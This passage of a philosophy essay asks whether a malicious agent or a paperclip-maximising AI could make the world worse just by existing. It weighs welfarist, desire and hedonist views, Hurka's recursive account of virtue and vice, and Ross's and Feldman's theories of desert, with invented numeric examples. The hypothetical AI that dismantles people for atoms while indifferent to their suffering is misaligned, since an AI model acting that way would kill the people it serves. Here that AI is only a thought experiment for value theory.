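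Each of these views is open to doubt. Mathison objects to the privation view with the example of Ryan, who wants a successful marriage, good health and a finished novel, but gets none of them. The privation view leaves Ryan's welfare at zero, however many more disappointments we add. The frustration view, though, seems wrong about harmless hopes. Susan, a scientist, enjoys the thought of winning a Nobel Prize and isn't troubled by the thought of not winning. On the frustration view, a good friend should urge her to give up this desire, because it will almost certainly make her worse off. Singer himself gave up the ledger because it implied that even the best-off person, who always has some unmet desires, would have been better off unborn.

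Mathison prefers an aversion view, on which getting what we are averse to is bad for us, and an unmet desire is bad for us only if we are also averse to its not being met. *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* also argues against the frustration view, on which not getting what you want is bad for you. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, thinks the frustration view is more plausible than its critics allow.

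The aversion view makes the maximiser's case especially difficult. We could describe its goal system as gaining a point for every filled region or as losing a point for every bare one. If 60 of 100 regions are filled, the first description gives a welfare of 60 and the second gives −40. Both predict the same choices, because the second score is always 100 lower than the first and so the same outcome scores highest on each. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour whether it desires paperclips or is averse to their absence.

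In people, feelings often show whether an attitude is a desire or an aversion. Timothy Schroeder, whose theory Mathison uses to explain the difference, gives the example of waiting for Adam. If you want Adam to be on time, you are pleased when he is, but if you are averse to his being late, you are relieved. The unfeeling maximiser is neither pleased nor relieved. Schroeder's theory ultimately defines desire and aversion by whether a mind treats something as a reward or a punishment, so how the maximiser learned its goal might provide some evidence. Without such evidence, there may be no fact about whether its welfare is positive or negative.

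A negative result measures how far an agent's ambitions exceed its success, so it doesn't show that wanting paperclips is bad. A philanthropist who wanted people in all 100 regions to flourish, but helped only 30 regions, would also have a welfare of −40 on the frustration view. Someone who thinks the maximiser is worse than nothing *because of what it wants* needs a different argument.

### Smart's deluded sadist

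The malicious agent is a harder case for welfarists because its happiness can consist of enjoying other people's pain. Moore thought that such pleasures could be bad in themselves. To test this idea, Smart imagined a universe with only one sentient being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible torment, and is delighted by this. Smart asked whether this universe is better or worse than one with no sentient beings, and than one whose only inhabitant is saddened by the same false belief.

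Smart preferred the universe with the deluded sadist. The sadist is happy, and since nobody else exists, "what harm can he do?"

Smart admitted that it is difficult not to feel immediate repugnance at the sadist, but thought he could explain the feeling. If you got an electric shock every time you tasted cheese as a child, you would come to find the taste itself disgusting. In our world sadists invariably do harm, so we come to dislike sadism in the same way. If strange psychological laws made every sadist's schemes backfire and do a great deal of good, we would feel more kindly towards sadists. Language adds to the confusion, because we call something "bad" both when we dislike it for itself and when we dislike what it leads to. We can easily tell these dislikes apart when a state of mind is sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, but not when it is almost always harmful.

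This explanation shows that we might find the sadist repugnant even if his pleasure were not bad in itself, but it doesn't show that his pleasure is good. Our approval of happiness could have a similar history, since the happy people we meet are usually enjoying something harmless. If learned associations discredit the judgment that sadistic pleasure is bad, a welfarist has to explain why they don't also discredit the judgment that all pleasure is good. Smart said he wasn't much moved to argue with anybody who disagreed with him, because in all actual cases the harm sadism does is reason enough to abhor it.

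Smart's verdict also depends more on hedonism than on the welfare-only principle. On an ordinary desire theory, a desire is satisfied only if what you want actually happens. The sadist's main desire is for others to be in torment, and it is frustrated because there are no others, so his life may be going badly for him even though he is delighted. The sad inhabitant gets his wish that nobody be in torment. Unless his wish to stop feeling sad is stronger, he could be better off than the sadist, which would reverse Smart's ranking. A welfarist can still agree with Smart by accepting a subjective version of the theory, described by Mathison, on which it is enough to believe that you have got what you want.

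### Fletcher's torturer and dentist

In Fletcher (2008), *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, Guy Fletcher defends hedonists on malicious pleasure in a world that has victims. The hedonism at issue here is about the value of whole outcomes, not just about welfare. Fletcher compares these cases, in which X performs the same act:

| What X does | X's pleasure | Y's pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
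| Tortures Y without enjoying it | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Tortures Y and enjoys it | 50 | −100 | −50 |

A hedonist has to say that the outcome is less bad when the torturer enjoys the torture. Fletcher thinks this seems outrageous partly because three things distract us.

One distraction is the wrongness of the act. Hedonism about value is not a theory of how people should act, though it may seem to favor torturing somebody over playing football if the torture gives more pleasure. A person could consistently combine it with a theory of rights on which torture is always forbidden. Comparing Fletcher's two cases avoids this distraction because X does the same thing in both.

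The torturer's character may also affect how we judge the pleasure. Being able to enjoy torture is a dangerous trait, and Fletcher agrees with Smart that people easily slide from disliking a trait for its effects to disliking the pleasure that goes with it. Fletcher also stipulates that Y, the victim, can't detect the pleasure, because knowing that your torturer is enjoying it would probably make the pain worse.

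Examples of malicious pleasure usually involve pointless suffering, which is the remaining distraction. Fletcher removes it by imagining two dentists who each perform the same painful extraction to prevent future toothache. One feels neither pleasure nor pain at the patient's suffering, while the other is a sadist who secretly enjoys it but causes no more pain than the extraction requires. Fletcher doesn't find it obviously wrong to say that the sadistic dentist's pleasure has some value. If it does, malicious pleasure isn't always worthless.

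Fletcher grants that some people will still think the outcome with the ordinary dentist is better. Law gives a similar case that supports their view. A sadistic superhero catches criminals and inflicts no more suffering than necessary, but enjoys inflicting it. In an otherwise identical world, a superhero does the same work without the enjoyment. Law finds it counterintuitive that the sadist's world should be better. Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, adds the case of killing a badly injured animal to end its suffering. We may be obliged to do it, but Playford thinks it would be wrong to enjoy it. None of the suffering in these examples is pointless, so Fletcher's third distraction can't explain the reaction. A hedonist could still attribute it to our dislike of the superhero's character.

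The dentist is also a rather mild sadist. A dentist who takes care to hurt the patient as little as possible doesn't seem to want suffering as an ultimate goal, whereas the malicious agent would hurt the patient more if it could. The example may persuade us because it removes most of the malice as well as the pointless pain.

Law objects more generally that a sadist's pleasure shouldn't count in favour of an outcome at all. Utilitarians will nearly always condemn torture, because the victim's pain outweighs the torturer's pleasure. But each additional spectator who enjoys it moves the total slightly in torture's favour. Someone who finds this objectionable will still do so even if the total never becomes positive.

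Law argues that sadistic pleasure benefits the sadist, which would stop welfarists from avoiding the problem by denying that it does. In one example, three people are near a public torture session. A good person is sickened by the sight, a sadist enjoys it, and another sadist walks past without noticing. The good person may have the best prospects in life. But if both sadists are already as depraved as they can be, so that watching doesn't harden them further, the one who watched seems slightly better off than the one who missed it.

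Scarre (2009), a utilitarian replying to Hugh Upton, denies that such pleasures add to happiness. He argues that people who enjoy the suffering of others like themselves implicitly insult their own human qualities, so they can't respect themselves as human beings. Law answers an earlier version of this argument with the example of a racist who is honest in business and kind to friends and family. The racist might have a deeper self-respect if he recognised everyone's humanity, but it doesn't follow that he has none. Scarre's argument is also hard to extend to an artificial agent that has no human qualities to insult.

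Playford argues that we can't judge a pleasure separately from its source. On this view, our capacity for pleasure works properly when we enjoy good things and malfunctions when we enjoy somebody's agony, so the pleasure is a further bad. This explains why the enjoyment seems to make things worse, but it depends on pleasure having a proper function. An agent built to enjoy others' suffering would be working as its designers intended, so Playford would need a standard of proper function that doesn't come from the designers.

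### Discounting bad desires

Some utilitarians accept most of the welfare-only view but refuse to count certain desires. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defines social utility, the total that morality should maximise, in terms of people's preferences. He replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He then excludes all antisocial preferences, and names sadism, envy, resentment and malice as examples.

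Harsanyi bases the exclusion on goodwill towards others, which he takes to be the foundation of utilitarian morality. No amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige me to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be counted. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, describes the problem that such proposals address. If we judge outcomes only by the utility they contain, we can't distinguish the utility of feeding a starving person from the utility of indulging that person's sadism.

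Excluding a malicious preference gives it zero weight, not negative weight. Suppose the 50 in Fletcher's second case measures how much the torturer wants Y to suffer. If we count this preference in full, the total is −50. If we exclude it, the total is −100, the same as when the torturer gets nothing from the torture. Anyone who thinks the torturer's satisfaction makes the outcome *worse* needs a total below −100, and Harsanyi's reasoning doesn't provide one because it only supports excluding the preference.

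Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences can even raise a malicious agent's score. If a powerless agent wants, with an intensity of 10, for a town to suffer, and the town thrives, the agent scores −10 on the frustration view. Harsanyi's exclusion removes the preference whether or not it is satisfied, so the −10 becomes zero. If the agent is also miserable, its ordinary wish not to be miserable still counts.

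Neither of Harsanyi's corrections applies to the unfeeling or the contented maximiser, because neither agent acts from a factual mistake or from ill will, even when its pursuit of paperclips kills everybody. Harsanyi could widen the exclusion to cover any preference that conflicts badly with other people's interests. But then he would also have to exclude many ordinary preferences, such as two people's equally strong wishes for the same scarce medicine.

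Another strategy is to treat some desires as defective, so that satisfying them does you no good. The usual examples include a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and John Rawls's imaginary man who only wants to count blades of grass. The grass counter is more like a maximiser, because his desire is pointless but not cruel. Some critics think that satisfying a defective desire adds nothing to the person's welfare, which gives it a value of zero, while others think that satisfying a cruel desire makes the person worse off, which gives it a negative value.

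Heathwood rejects both claims. He grants that the terrorist's life is morally terrible and that the grass counter's lacks excellence, but thinks each man is well off as long as he keeps getting what he wants. This can explain part of our anger at the terrorist. It is unjust that such a horrible person is doing so well, which couldn't be true if he weren't doing well. Heathwood can accept this because he doesn't think welfare alone determines how good an outcome is. He suggests that an outcome's value may also depend on whether people deserve their welfare and whether it comes from something base or pointless. He therefore rejects the welfare-only principle, as do philosophers who think malice is bad in itself.

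To give a malicious agent negative value while still counting only welfare, a welfarist has to say that cruel satisfactions are bad *for the agent*. This has the odd implication that the more the agent succeeds, the worse its own life goes, so we would have a reason to stop it for its own sake, even if its victims were imaginary. The claim also wouldn't give negative value to a sealed maximiser that enjoys its paperclips. Its value would be zero if pleasure in something pointless is worth nothing, and positive if all pleasure counts.

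## Can caring about the wrong things be bad in itself?

The idea that wanting something bad can be bad in itself, which welfarists reject, has a long history. *Moore in the Middle* (Hurka 2003) traces it to Aristotle, who thought that pleasure in a good activity is good and pleasure in a bad activity is bad. Hastings Rashdall, Franz Brentano and W. D. Ross all later held that an attitude can be good or bad because of what it is directed at. If they were right, an agent's wanting something can make the world worse even if the agent never gets it and never affects anybody. That would supply the premise missing from Pumo's argument. But this idea is much easier to apply to cruelty than to a passion for paperclips.

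### Moore on the love of evil

In *The Ideal*, the final chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore thought that some great evils consist in loving what is evil or ugly. His main example is cruelty, which involves enjoying other people's pain. Others consist in hating what is good or beautiful, as in envy and contempt. He thought each of these attitudes combines an awareness of an object with an emotion towards it. The enjoyment in cruelty is the same emotion found in the greatest goods, such as delight in a friend's good qualities, but it is terrible because it has the wrong object.

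Moore gave two reasons to think that we object to more in cruelty than the victim's pain. First, if we hold the amount of pain fixed, the situation still seems worse the more somebody delights in it. Second, he thought cruelty was just as odious when the pain was purely imaginary, which is the opposite of Smart's verdict on the deluded sadist. The first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on a case that people disagree about so sharply. It shows that we are judging the delight, but it doesn't prove that the delight is bad in itself, since Smart could say that we have learned to dislike delight of that kind.

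Moore also thought that a cruel person's beliefs affect how bad the cruelty is. Enjoying something evil is considerably worse if you know that it is evil than if you make no judgment about its value. "Strangely enough", he added, it is also worse if you wrongly believe that it is good. Hating something good is likewise worse if you know that it is good, but it is less bad if you mistakenly think that it is bad.

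On Moore's view, a malicious agent that enjoys others' suffering is close to the worst case if it fully understands that suffering is evil. Oddly, it is somewhat less bad if it is the kind of mind Bostrom imagined, which plans brilliantly but can't grasp moral facts. The paperclip maximiser doesn't fit either of Moore's descriptions, because paperclips are neither evil nor especially ugly, and the maximiser doesn't hate the people it dismantles.

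### Hurka's four clauses

Moore's remarks about attitudes are scattered through his book. Hurka brings them together as four principles, which he also defends in his own work. They presuppose a list of things that are good or evil to begin with. Pleasure and knowledge might be on the list of goods, and pain and false belief on the list of evils. The principles then add:

- Loving something good for itself is good, as when you are glad that a stranger is happy.
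- Hating something good for itself is evil, as when somebody's success pains you.
- Loving something evil for itself is evil, as when you delight in somebody's pain.
- Hating something evil for itself is good, as when somebody's pain distresses you.

"Loving" something here means desiring it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it, according to the definition Um (2023) quotes. "Hating" something means desiring or pursuing its nonexistence, or being pained by its existence (Wiegman and Dale 2024, *The co-evolution of virtue and desert*). Moore wrote almost entirely about enjoyment, a focus Hurka considers implausibly narrow. The breadth of these definitions is important for artificial agents, because a machine that can't enjoy anything may still be able to pursue things.

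The words "for itself" are just as important. A patient who wants a painful injection to get well doesn't love pain for itself. Similarly, a maximiser that destroys people for their atoms doesn't hate people or their happiness for their own sake.

Hurka calls the account recursive because the clauses apply to their own results, and can do so any number of times. Suppose Anna is happy and Ben is glad about it. Ben's gladness is good, so if Clara is pleased that Ben is glad, her pleasure is good too. If Ben is envious instead, his envy is evil, and if Clara enjoys his envy, her enjoyment is evil too.

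All four clauses follow one pattern, which is that an attitude is good when it matches the value of its object and evil when it clashes with it. We can express this as a multiplication. Let *v* be the value of the object, positive for goods and negative for evils. Let *s* be the strength of the attitude, from 1 for the strongest love to −1 for the strongest hatred. The simplest formula for the attitude's value is then

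*k* × *s* × *v*,

where *k* is a positive constant. Loving an evil multiplies a positive number by a negative one, so the result is negative, and hating an evil multiplies two negatives, so the result is positive. The formula also reflects Moore's observation that cruelty gets worse both when the pain is greater and when the enjoyment is greater.

### Why an attitude is worth less than its object

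Philosophers disagree about how large *k* should be. Ross thought that virtue was infinitely more valuable than anything else, and Rashdall thought that a good attitude was always worth more than its object. Hurka holds that the attitude is always worth less than its object, so *k* is below 1. He argues that compassion for a pain can't be as good as the pain is evil. If it were, a world with both would be at least as good as a world with neither. Moore had used the same point against the claim that God is justified in permitting suffering because it gives us something to be compassionate about. Suikkanen (2013) gives a more everyday example in *Review of Thomas Hurka's Drawing Morals*. If Hurka's principle were false, a teacher's desire that a student learn something could be worth more than the student's learning it.

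An attitude can still outweigh things other than its object. Hurka supposes that an attitude can have up to half its object's value, so pursuing ten units of pleasure for someone else could be worth five units, which is more than one unit of pleasure for yourself.

The principle limits the value of each attitude, but not the combined value of several people's attitudes. If *k* is one half, three people's wholehearted compassion for a pain of 10 is worth 15 in total, so the world seems to be better with the pain. Anyone who shares Moore's reason for accepting the principle should want to rule this out too, which would take a further principle. When a single malicious agent delights in a disaster, though, the principle implies that its malice is bad but never as bad as the disaster.

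### Malice, callousness and selfishness

The formula gives an attitude of zero strength a value of zero. Hurka (1997) notes in *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue* that the classical versions of the theory had the same result, but he prefers to add that indifference to good and evil is itself evil. The table shows one simple way to do this, using a good worth 10 and a *k* of one half. The right-hand column subtracts 1 from each value, so indifference falls below zero.

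| Attitude to a good worth 10 | Classical version | Version where indifference is evil |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest love | 5 | 4 |
| Moderate love | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Indifference | 0 | −1 |
| Moderate hatred | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Strongest hatred | −5 | −6 |

This addition allows *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (Hurka 2001) to distinguish three kinds of vice. Pure vices, such as malice, involve loving an evil or hating a good. Vices of indifference, such as callousness, involve not caring about a good or an evil at all. Vices of disproportion, such as selfishness, involve caring far too much about some goods compared with others.

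The last kind depends on a standard of proportion. Hurka (2010) explains in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* that if one person's pleasure would be ten times greater than another's, ideally you should want it ten times as much. Small departures from this ideal aren't vices. Someone who cares 30 percent more about her own good than about other people's is slightly selfish but still reasonably virtuous. The standard also explains what is wrong with caring more about being kind than about the people who need kindness, an attitude Um calls possessive. Kindness is worth less than the happiness it aims at, so loving kindness more is disproportionate.

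Malice is usually worse than callousness, and callousness worse than selfishness, but a normally lesser vice can be worse when it concerns a much greater good or evil. Hurka's example is Adolf Eichmann, who cared more about being promoted in the SS than about the suffering of millions of Jews. On this description, Eichmann had only a vice of disproportion, but it was immense because the suffering he cared so little about was so great.

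### Which clause applies to the maximiser?

The malicious agent clearly has a vice on this account, because it loves an evil and, if it also resents people's happiness, hates a good. Having this vice doesn't require power, so the watcher in the sealed moon station has the same vice as a tyrant with an army. If the watcher has attitudes in the relevant sense, the account supports the claim that an agent's existence can be bad in itself.

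The paperclip maximiser is a harder case because it loves something that is neither good nor evil. Hurka holds that loving or hating a neutral thing is neutral. In the formula *v* is zero, so the love of paperclips has zero value however obsessive it becomes. The maximiser also loves its factories, which destroy people. *Virtue as Loving the Good* (1992), an early statement of Hurka's account, includes a clause that it is good in itself to love what is instrumentally good, because that is an appropriate response to one kind of good. We could add a matching clause that it is evil in itself to love what is instrumentally evil. But the maximiser loves its factories because they produce paperclips, not because they kill, so it still wouldn't be loving them for anything evil.

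So none of the four clauses gives the maximiser negative value, and on the classical version it is no worse than a rock. Its disvalue must come from disproportion or indifference.

Hurka says that loving something neutral much more than one loves some good can make the combination of attitudes evil on balance, and he calls this vice fetishism. A paperclip maximiser that would exchange every living thing for one more paperclip is an extreme case. But it is hard to say how bad disproportion is by itself. Ordinary love is often disproportionate too. Parents care far more about their own child than about a stranger's equally valuable child, and few people think this makes them bad. The maximiser seems so bad less because it loves paperclips than because it gives everything else no weight.

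So the case against it depends mostly on whether indifference is evil or merely not good. One of Hurka's best-known arguments doesn't settle this. As Wiegman and Dale recount it, he compares two worlds. In one, nature is kind and people live very pleasantly, but they don't care about each other's pleasure. In the other, there is some disease and fewer resources, and people enjoy less pleasure overall, but they care about each other's happiness. Many people would rather create the second world, which suggests that altruism is good in itself. It doesn't show that the indifferent people are bad, because the altruistic world could still be better if indifference were neither good nor bad.

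A better argument for Hurka's addition is that some indifference seems worse than a mere lack of compassion. If someone heard that a flood had drowned thousands of people, understood what this meant, and went back to a crossword without the slightest concern, we would usually think something was wrong with them, not just that they had missed an opportunity for compassion. This is only an intuition, and a defender of the classical version could say that we are shocked by how dangerous such a person might be. But our evidence that malice is bad is of the same sort.

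A critic might also say that a rock is indifferent to floods, so indifference can't make the maximiser worse than a rock. Lillehammer, in *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*, analyses indifference partly by how sensitive somebody's orientation towards an object is to that object's nature and state. A rock isn't sensitive to people in any way. A maximiser might track where people are, what they fear and how they are likely to resist, and still treat their fear as relevant only to its schedule. It is natural to call that callousness, which it would be silly to attribute to a rock.

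On this reply, the verdict depends on what the maximiser knows. Hurka says the simplest virtues concern goods and evils we know about, though wanting to find out about them is also a virtue. A sealed maximiser that had never heard of people couldn't be callous towards them in the simplest sense. At most, we could criticise it for not wondering whether there was anybody to care about.

### A worked example

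Suppose the contented maximiser is alone in the moon station with a telescope and a heap of paperclips, and can't affect anything outside. Through the telescope it sees a town whose people have 900 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering. It understands this and doesn't care. Its own pleasure is worth 60. Suppose also that indifference has a disvalue of one tenth of whatever the agent is indifferent to, and that the overall disproportion in its attitudes is worth −20. All these numbers are invented.

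| Part of the agent's life | Value |
|---|---|
| Pleasure in its paperclips | 60 |
| Love of paperclips, considered as an attitude | 0 |
| Indifference to the town's happiness | −90 |
| Indifference to the town's suffering | −10 |
| Disproportion among its attitudes | −20 |
| Total | −60 |

In general, let *p* be the agent's pleasure, *G* and *E* the amounts of good and evil it knows about and ignores, *i* the disvalue of ignoring one unit, and *d* the disvalue of its disproportion. Its value is

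*p* − *i*(*G* + *E*) − *d*,

and this falls below zero when *i*(*G* + *E*) + *d* is greater than *p*. With the other numbers unchanged, the contented maximiser has negative value only if the town contains more than 400 units of happiness and suffering combined. A maximiser overlooking a hamlet with 300 units would be worth 10. One overlooking the original town would need more than 120 units of pleasure to have positive value.

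If *i* is zero, as on the classical version, the total for the original example is 40. So whether this agent is worse than nothing depends on Hurka's addition to the theory. A malicious agent in the same station would be worse than nothing even without that addition. If it wanted the townspeople to suffer and hated their happiness, both as strongly as possible, the classical formula with a *k* of one half would give its attitudes a value of −500.

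We might also doubt the example because the maximiser gets worse as the town grows, even though its goal and feelings stay the same. Hurka can say that ignoring a city is more callous than ignoring a hamlet, just as a sadist who enjoys a massacre is worse than one who enjoys seeing someone stub a toe. That seems right, but it is harder to accept that the same indifferent mind could become enormously worse overnight by learning that a billion planets are inhabited.

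Where we set the zero point is also partly a matter of choice. Hurka mentions a version of his theory on which well-proportioned attitudes have positive value as a combination, so that only serious disproportion falls below zero. He thinks the choice between the two versions is arbitrary. It makes little difference to the maximiser, whose disproportion is extreme on any scale. But an agent that cared about people a fair amount and about paperclips rather too much might have negative value on one version and positive value on the other. Robert Adams avoids such calculations. In *A Theory of Virtue*, he agrees that virtue is good in itself, but he offers no algorithm for it and leaves such judgments largely to moral perceptiveness. His approach seems more realistic about how precise we can be, though it gives us no way to work out when an agent's pleasure outweighs its callousness.

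### Does the account judge the same pleasure twice?

Hurka holds that malicious pleasure is good because it is pleasure and evil because it is malicious. Usually the evil is greater, so the pleasure is evil on balance. But he accepts that intense pleasure at someone's mild distress, as when we laugh at a slightly malicious joke, can be good on balance.

Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, objects to this double assessment. Recursive definitions normally have a starting rule and a rule for building on it, and nothing qualifies under both. For example, 1 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number gives another. But Hurka's starting rule is that all pleasure is good, so pleasure in a friend's happiness is good under that rule and good again because it is love of something good.

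Hurka relies on this overlap when he argues against what he calls the conditionality view, on which pleasure in something evil isn't good at all. He argues that stating this view requires saying that pleasure is good except when it is about something evil. But the evils include envy, which is pain at something good, so to know what is evil we would already have to know which pleasures are good. Hiller removes this circularity by limiting the starting rule, that pleasure is good, to pleasures that aren't about anything, such as the taste of chocolate, and pleasures about neutral things. Pleasures about other pleasures and pains fall under the recursive clauses alone. If A enjoys some chocolate, B envies A, and C enjoys B's envy, we can work out that A's pleasure is good, B's pain is evil and C's pleasure is evil, in that order.

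Hiller is right that this works, so Hurka's argument doesn't rule out the conditionality view. We have to choose between the two accounts by what they imply. Suppose a malicious agent gets 30 units of pleasure from someone's suffering, and let *k* again be one half and the attitude as strong as possible. If the suffering is 100, Hurka's account gives the agent's delight a value of 30 − 50 = −20, and Hiller's gives −50. If the suffering is only 40, Hurka's gives 10 and Hiller's gives −20. People who see nothing good in a torturer's enjoyment will prefer Hiller's results, while people who think a mildly cruel joke can be worth laughing at may prefer Hurka's.

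The change makes no difference for the contented maximiser. Paperclips are neutral, so its pleasure in them is good on both accounts. Anyone who thinks its happiness is worthless needs another reason.

Hiller also finds it odd that one state could be both good and evil, as compassionate pain is for Hurka. Hurka points out that we sometimes hide our injuries from friends to spare them the pain of sympathising, which makes sense only if that pain is bad. Hiller replies that we could accept this by calling all pain evil and dropping both clauses about hating. But then a watcher made miserable by the town's happiness would be no worse than someone equally miserable from toothache. That gives up too much of what is distinctive about envy and malice just to avoid states that are good in one way and bad in another.

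### Is vice bad only through its effects?

Some philosophers think that vice is bad only because of what it leads to. Moore defined virtue as a disposition that produces good results. Perrine's *Value Approaches to Virtue and Vice* describes Julia Driver's modern version of this view, on which a vice is a trait that systematically produces more bad than good in the actual world. Perrine's counterexample is a misanthrope who lives alone in the woods and would eagerly kill anybody who came onto his property, but nobody ever comes. His misanthropy seems to be a great vice even though it has never hurt anyone.

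Driver could answer that misanthropy generally does a great deal of harm, and that the hermit has the same trait as the misanthropes who cause it. This works for the hermit, but less well for a strange artificial mind. If only one agent has ever wanted nothing but paperclips, and it has always been completely sealed off from the world, then that goal has never done any harm. Driver would have to say that the goal isn't a vice, or else classify it with other kinds of callousness that have done harm.

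Perrine suggests judging a trait by the actions and attitudes it would produce in the situations that trigger it. By that standard, the hermit and the sealed maximiser both have terrible traits. But showing that a trait is a vice doesn't show that it makes the world worse. While the hermit is asleep and hates nobody, his readiness to kill is like the plans for a bomb that nobody will ever build. Anyone who thinks he makes the world worse even then has to say that the disposition itself has negative value, not only the hatred it would produce. Hurka's account applies more naturally to him when he is awake and hating people.

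Wiegman and Dale attack the intuitions behind Hurka's account by explaining where they might have come from. Animals often benefit from watching how others treat third parties. Cleaner wrasse, for example, eat parasites off larger reef fish, but they sometimes cheat and bite healthy flesh. A reef fish that sees this is less likely to let the same wrasse clean it. In a species that depends on reputation, it would be useful to value good dispositions in others directly, without working out the benefits each time. We would then feel that virtue was good in itself, whether or not it was.

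This explanation would cover our dislike of the maximiser as well as of malice, since an agent that doesn't care about us is also a bad partner. It somewhat weakens any case that relies on intuition alone. Wiegman and Dale go further and conclude that it debunks these intuitions as evidence that virtue is objectively good in itself. But someone who thinks that all value ultimately depends on what we care about could accept their history of these intuitions and still value kindness for its own sake. Their objection also has the same weakness as Smart's explanation of our disgust at the sadist, because evolution can also explain why we think pleasure is good.

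### Can an agent be vicious without feelings?

The unfeeling maximiser has no pleasure to add positive value, so in the worked example it would be worth −120 instead of −60, but only if it has attitudes at all.

On Moore's analysis, an agent without emotions doesn't have these attitudes, because an attitude includes an emotion. Hurka's position is less clear. In *Moore in the Middle*, he also describes the attitudes that matter as emotions, though he disagrees with Moore about how they relate to their objects. But he defines loving to include desiring and pursuing, neither of which obviously requires emotion. Copp and Sobel (2004) observe in *Morality and Virtue* that Hurka uses "attitude" very broadly.

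Rashdall denied that virtue could be a mere capacity to produce pleasure, which a bottle of old port also has. He thought virtue depended on a will directed towards the good. An unfeeling malicious agent has more than a capacity to cause harm, because it represents people's suffering and selects its actions to bring that suffering about. If pursuing something is enough for loving it, the agent loves an evil. Heathwood's account of genuine desire might suggest that love also requires some felt attraction, in which case the agent only behaves as though it loved an evil.

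Callousness raises an extra difficulty, because we call people callous when they don't feel the sympathy we would expect of them, and nobody expects sympathy from a machine that can't feel. A defender of the account could reply that callousness is mainly a matter of what you treat as a reason. Copp and Sobel note that for Rosalind Hursthouse, who doesn't share Hurka's approach, an honest person has certain emotions about honesty but also reasons in a characteristic way and notices when honesty is at issue. The unfeeling maximiser has no emotions, but it does reason in a characteristic way, and it never treats anybody's agony as a reason to stop. Its designers could have given it a goal that took agony into account without giving it any feelings. Its disregard for agony is still a failing, but a much slighter one than human callousness, so a smaller value for *i* would seem appropriate.

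### Does it matter that the agent never chose its goals?

Nobody asked the maximiser whether it wanted to want paperclips, so it may seem unfair to count the goal against it.

The maximiser might be bad in itself even though it would be unfair to blame it for having its goal. Hurka points out that a theory of value, unlike a theory of right action, covers things that nobody chose. It is bad if somebody suffers because of an unforeseeable accident, and good if somebody is born with a virtuous character. By the same reasoning, it could be bad if a mind comes into existence with a vicious character. Hurka also says that people whose attitudes are out of proportion needn't have acted wrongly, since they often can't control what they care about.

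On this account, how an agent came to have a goal can still matter if the goal rests on a belief about what is good. Hurka imagines a Nazi whose trusted parents taught him as a child that exterminating the Jews was right. The man has never met any Jews or encountered a good reason to change his mind, and he acts from this belief rather than from hatred. Hurka accepts that his pursuit of extermination could be intrinsically good, although its effects would make it enormously evil all things considered. He adds that these circumstances are highly unusual and probably didn't apply to any actual Nazi.

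This defence doesn't apply to the standard maximiser, because it doesn't believe that paperclips are good. But suppose a different machine had sincerely and blamelessly concluded that paperclips were the most valuable things in the universe, and made them for that reason. It would be just as dangerous, but on Hurka's account its devotion might be admirable in itself. Moore's remarks suggest that the effect of a mistaken belief depends on the attitude it accompanies. A sadist is worse if he falsely believes that suffering is good, while someone who hates people is less bad if he falsely believes that they are worthless.

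## Can a bad agent's happiness make the world worse?

On Hurka's account of vice, it is vicious for a malicious agent to enjoy other people's pain, but not to enjoy a piece of music, because music isn't evil. Many people would still be uneasy about such an agent enjoying the music, because they think an agent this bad doesn't deserve to enjoy anything.

Someone who holds a theory of desert can accept that a bad agent's life is going well for it, as Heathwood does with the happy terrorist, and still deny that its welfare must make the world better. Some theories of desert imply that its welfare makes the world worse. Since happiness can be undeserved even if it affects nobody else, a theory of this kind could imply that even a powerless agent has negative value.

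### Kant's spectator and Ross's two worlds

Kant gave the best-known expression of the idea in the *Groundwork*, translated into English as *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. He wrote that an impartial rational spectator can never take pleasure in seeing a being without a single feature of a good will enjoy "unbroken prosperity". He concluded that a good will seems to be a condition of even being worthy of happiness. Because the spectator is impartial, envy or an old grudge can't explain the reaction.

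The being in Kant's example only has to lack a good will, so the example covers the contented maximiser, which wishes nobody harm but has no goodwill either. However, Kant wrote only that the sight gives the spectator no pleasure, not that it causes pain. We also take no pleasure in things we consider worthless, so the example fits a value of zero at least as well as a negative one.

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) treated the matching of happiness to virtue as a good in its own right, alongside virtue, knowledge and pleasure. He compared two imaginary worlds with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second it is the reverse. Ross expected almost everyone to prefer the first. Since the totals are equal, the difference must come from who is happy and who is miserable. A utilitarian who just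 adds up pleasure and pain has to rank the worlds equally, and can't reply that rewarding virtue encourages more of it, because the totals already include any such effects.

Ross's argument is a strong one for thinking that the match between character and welfare matters, but it doesn't show that a vicious person's happiness makes the world worse. Suppose each world has one virtuous and one vicious person, one with a welfare of 10 and the other with −10, and we count the vicious person's welfare at half weight. The world where the virtuous person is happy scores 10 − 5 = 5, and the other scores −10 + 5 = −5. We get Ross's ranking even though the vicious person's happiness still counts as good. Ross seems to have wanted more than a discount, since Tam (2003) cites him as describing justice as giving pleasure to the virtuous and pain to the vicious.

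### Feldman's adjustments

Fred Feldman proposed adjusting the value of each person's pleasure and pain according to what that person deserves. As Feit and Kershnar describe it in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, if someone deserves 10 units of pleasure and gets them, Feldman counts the episode as worth 20, because justice adds to the value of the pleasure. If someone deserves to suffer but gets pleasure instead, the pleasure is worth less than usual.

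Feldman considered two ways to understand "less". On the first, the undeserved pleasure is worth nothing, however much of it there is. On the second, which he thought more extreme, the pleasure can have negative value, so that something good for the wicked person is bad for the world.

The idea that happiness can have negative value is less strange than it sounds, because Feldman also applied it to good people. He thought that if a saint deserves a wonderful life but gets one barely worth living, that life could have negative value because it falls so far short of what the saint deserves, even though the saint's welfare is slightly above zero. If so, it is at least coherent to say that happiness can also have negative value when somebody deserves much less than they get.

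### A curve for a vicious agent

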